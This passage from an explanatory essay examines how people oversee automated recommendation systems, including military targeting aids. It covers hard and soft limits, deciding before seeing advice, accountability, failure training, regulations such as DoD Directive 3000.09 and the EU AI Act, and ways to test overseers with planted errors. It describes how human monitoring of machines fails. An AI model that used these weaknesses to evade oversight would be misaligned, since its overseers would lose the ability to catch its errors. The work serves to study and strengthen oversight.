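The NATO group also recommended that decision aids for command let the operator change an assumption and see how the recommendation changes. In Myers's invented hunt for a rebel leader, this would have exposed the choice that moved the probability from 32 to 47 per cent. Some experimental evidence supports giving operators this sort of influence. In a simulation with several unmanned vehicles, people who could adjust an automated planner's priorities during the mission had better awareness of the situation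 and more confidence in their performance, though greater confidence is useful only if their decisions are good enough to justify it.

Independent assessment is harder when an operator takes over mid-mission. Draper and colleagues advised that the incoming operator should understand the situation at least as well as the outgoing one and be able to predict what will happen next. They recommended checklists and regular training for these handovers. The advice is sensible for an operator who inherits a list of targets, but the task group's summary includes no test of how much it reduces errors.

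### Hard and soft limits

Designers can also restrict what either party can do. The operator cannot exceed a hard limit, such as the stall protection on many Airbus airliners. A soft limit resists the operator but gives way to extra force or another deliberate action. On a Boeing 777, for example, the controls become heavier near the maximum angle of attack, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

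A hard limit lets the pilot immediately command the aircraft's full performance without judging where the danger begins. But the computer also overrides the pilot when it has the wrong data or the situation is unusual. Both effects appeared when US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in 2009. The Airbus's protections kept it from stalling at low speed, but American investigators found that they also weakened its response when the captain pulled back just before touchdown.

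A soft limit stops the machine from having the last word, as long as the operator knows how to get past it. Whether it produces better results depends on how well he can tell a mistaken intervention from a correct one. Suppose that a limit takes effect 100 times, and that it is right in 95 cases and wrong in five. A hard limit leaves five bad outcomes. If the operator breaks through a soft limit in four of the five wrong cases, he can also break through in up to four of the 95 correct ones before the soft limit does worse:

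4 ÷ 95 ≈ 4.2%

This assumes that every bad outcome is equally harmful. An operator who overrides 10 per cent of correct interventions would be better off with the hard limit, even though he catches most of the mistaken ones.

A ban on firing near schools will restrain Burridge's bully only if it is a hard limit, since he can push through a soft one. But a hard limit depends on an accurate map. If nobody has marked the school, the limit won't protect it, and if the map still shows a school in a building that is now empty, the operator may be unable to protect troops nearby.

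The delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of hard limits on an operator's choices. They concluded that designers can remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains, although restricting choices in this way did not detectably improve accuracy.

The "mandatory" label at the Allegheny County hotline was a soft limit, which call workers could override with an extra step. They rejected a third of the labels, so requiring an extra step does not necessarily end independent judgement. A more burdensome step, however, could penalise workers for disagreeing.

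Taylor and colleagues report that pilots guardedly accepted a computer that could take over as a "safety net" when they were incapacitated, but that letting it override their authority "proved hard to sell". Engineers have since narrowed such interventions in automatic ground-collision avoidance and the redesigned MCAS by limiting when the computer acts or how strongly.

### Asking for a judgement first

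An operator who never formed his own opinion can't compare it with the machine's advice. Some designers therefore ask people to record a provisional answer before they see the advice. This should reduce how much a suggestion shapes their search, an effect that misled some of the pilots planning a route around the Texas storms. It doesn't recover information that the software has already filtered out.

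In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea with 199 people. The participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. Some saw a simulated AI's recommendation at once, with an explanation or a statement of its confidence. Others had to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues called these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they were meant to make people think.

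People followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often with the forcing designs than with the ordinary explanations. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so an employer who chose software by asking staff which version they liked could easily reject the safer one. The main result combines the three designs, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding first.

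Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) examined the order of decisions more directly in *Who Goes First?* Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in animals' X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower.

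So deciding first can make a person more independent without making him more discerning. Suppose that a machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, that its user would otherwise follow it every time, and that the new procedure leads him to reject 5 per cent of its advice, right or wrong:

Right advice rejected: 95 × 0.05 = 4.75

Wrong advice rejected: 5 × 0.05 = 0.25

The procedure would be worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation did more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of some attacks on civilians, but a better procedure would concentrate rejections on the machine's mistakes. People need some evidence to recognise those mistakes.

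Time pressure may also change the results. Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles and found that having less time changed which forms of AI assistance were most useful. The operator of four drones could not record a first judgement on all 60 proposals, since even one minute each would fill the hour. He might record one for every proposed attack and leave the route changes to a contract.

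### Answering for accuracy

Holding people accountable for their decisions addresses both the computer's apparent authority and the temptation to use it as an excuse. Cummings supported this idea by citing a flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), which shows that it matters what people are held accountable for.

Students expected to account for either their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their skill at tracking the target. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong prompts. Those accountable for speed or tracking did not show the same improvement, so people seem to put their effort into what they expect to explain.

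A commander who asks only how many targets an operator processed may therefore encourage the wrong behaviour, even if he holds the operator strictly to account. The reported naviHealth targets had a similar flaw, because they made case managers accountable for departures from a forecast rather than for whether a patient was ready to go home.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect. Experienced crews may have had their own sense of responsibility, which a researcher's instructions could do little to change. Accountability can also make people defensive, so an operator may examine the evidence closely and still choose the answer that is easier to defend.

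### Practising with a machine that fails

Warnings that a machine may be wrong are easy to give, but people often forget them once the machine has worked well for a while. In failure training, the trainer makes the machine produce a bad recommendation, so trainees experience an error themselves and learn where to find the evidence against it. This should help with lost skill as well as excessive trust.

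Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this training with 24 people who operated a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All participants heard that the aid could make mistakes, but only some experienced its mistakes during training. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

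People who had experienced failures checked more, but still didn't check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least. Because the experiment had so few participants, it gives much better evidence about checking than about how many disasters the training would prevent.

The improvement may also fade. A crew that practises with a faulty machine in January and then sees six months of correct recommendations has good reason to relax. Regular practice on the operational equipment could help, but a false target on a live screen is dangerous. The NATO group described a Dutch training system for fighter aircraft that put a small "v" beside every virtual object so that crews would not confuse it with a real one. The label is necessary for safety, but trainees who see it know they are being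 tested. A separate simulator avoids this problem but takes crews away from their work.

### What the rules require

Official rules rarely specify any of these tested methods. They usually state what kind of human involvement is required and let developers or commanders decide how to achieve it.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The current version replaced a 2012 text in January 2023 and was still in force in early 2026. It requires realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development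 and again before use. It is less clear how far these requirements apply to software such as Maven, which recommends targets but isn't itself a weapon.

British policy is similarly flexible. In its 2022 statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In November 2024 it issued JSP 936, an internal directive on making military AI dependable. Flexibility makes sense, because a missile-defence battery with seconds to respond needs different arrangements from a team that plans a bombing raid over several days. But a commander could call almost any arrangement appropriate unless required to show what the human involvement achieves.

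Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more detailed. It covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, policing and public benefits, but not systems used only for military purposes. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting or rejecting their output, and stopping them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of their own possible automation bias, a term the law uses.

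These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for some systems, to August 2028.

Comparing the requirements with the experiments shows how uneven the support for them is:

| Requirement | Where it appears | What tests suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Operators are aware of automation bias | AI Act | A warning is not enough. Skitka's students knew the aid could be wrong and followed most of its wrong prompts |
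| Operators can reject the output or stop the system | AI Act | They need this power, but people who have it often approve mistakes |
| Operators can understand the interface | Directive 3000.09, AI Act | The design matters. Pilots coped better with faulty descriptions than with faulty commands |
| Two people separately confirm certain biometric identifications | AI Act | Pairs of students who worked together did no better than individuals. Separate checks might do better |
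| The system undergoes realistic testing | Directive 3000.09 | This could reveal poor oversight if real operators take part and the machine makes mistakes |

The three texts neither require nor forbid asking operators for their own judgement before they see the machine's output. An agency could therefore use this safeguard, which researchers have tested, to meet a general duty.

### Ben Green's objection

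Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so an agency may adopt a system that the public would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, both the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing the system.

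The first step of the argument, that people are unreliable supervisors, has much experimental support, although the Allegheny call workers show that it isn't always true. The second step, that oversight rules help flawed systems gain acceptance, is harder to test. Researchers would need to find agencies that adopted a system because of such a rule and would have refused it otherwise. Green's case for this step rests mainly on how the policies work and what they allow officials to say.

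Faas and colleagues found some support for his concern in their results. The participants improved only when they had no meaningful choice left, so Faas and colleagues questioned whether the law should require a human overseer in that situation. They also agreed with Sarah Sterz and colleagues that a pseudo-choice, such as a refusal that cannot save the drone, should not satisfy rules like the AI Act.

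One reply to Green is that agencies can test oversight before they rely on it. Green largely accepts this, and his proposed reform would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to review and approve both. He would not consider a successful test sufficient, because people may reasonably object to a use of algorithms even when somebody supervises it well.

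### Testing the overseer

A useful test would measure the operator and the machine together. Testers would plant wrong recommendations among correct ones, keep the workload and time limits realistic, and count mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals. They would compare the results with those of people working without the machine.

Small tests can give false reassurance. If operators catch all 20 planted mistakes, they could still miss up to about 14 per cent of such mistakes in future, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would have to catch about 300 in a row to lower that figure to 1 per cent. Both calculations assume that the planted mistakes resemble the real ones, which is the hardest condition to meet for a system that will face a new enemy in a new place.

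Testing is also slow when mistakes are rare. At 60 proposals an hour, a machine that errs once in 200 proposals makes one mistake every three hours and 20 minutes on average. Testers who plant an error in one of every ten proposals will finish sooner, but they will also keep the operator unusually alert. They could begin with a high error rate to test whether he can recognise the errors, then run long sessions with few errors to test whether he still notices them.

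These tests are expensive, and their results may change whenever the software or the staff do. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum (2025) point out that regulators checking compliance with the AI Act must choose between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which require far more resources and have to fit the context. For example, a checklist that confirms a stop button exists can't show whether a tired operator will press it in time.

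In her essay for Technology and Society, Mary Cummings proposed putting less weight on the last-minute check. She thought "meaningful human control", campaigners' term for the human role they want to preserve, was too vague to be a standard. People under severe time pressure cannot weigh everything on a battlefield, and she thought their most meaningful decision was the earlier one about which targets to attack and under what conditions. A separate certification would have to show that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She also wanted to end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

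This approach avoids asking an operator for a judgement he has no time to make. But Cummings acknowledged that engineers did not yet know how to predict the errors of systems based on machine learning. Certification also would not correct a bad target list. The bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, for example, was guided accurately to the wrong building. Such cases call for testing the analysts and lawyers who approve targets days or weeks beforehand. An examiner could plant a few outdated records in an exercise and count how many reach the final list.
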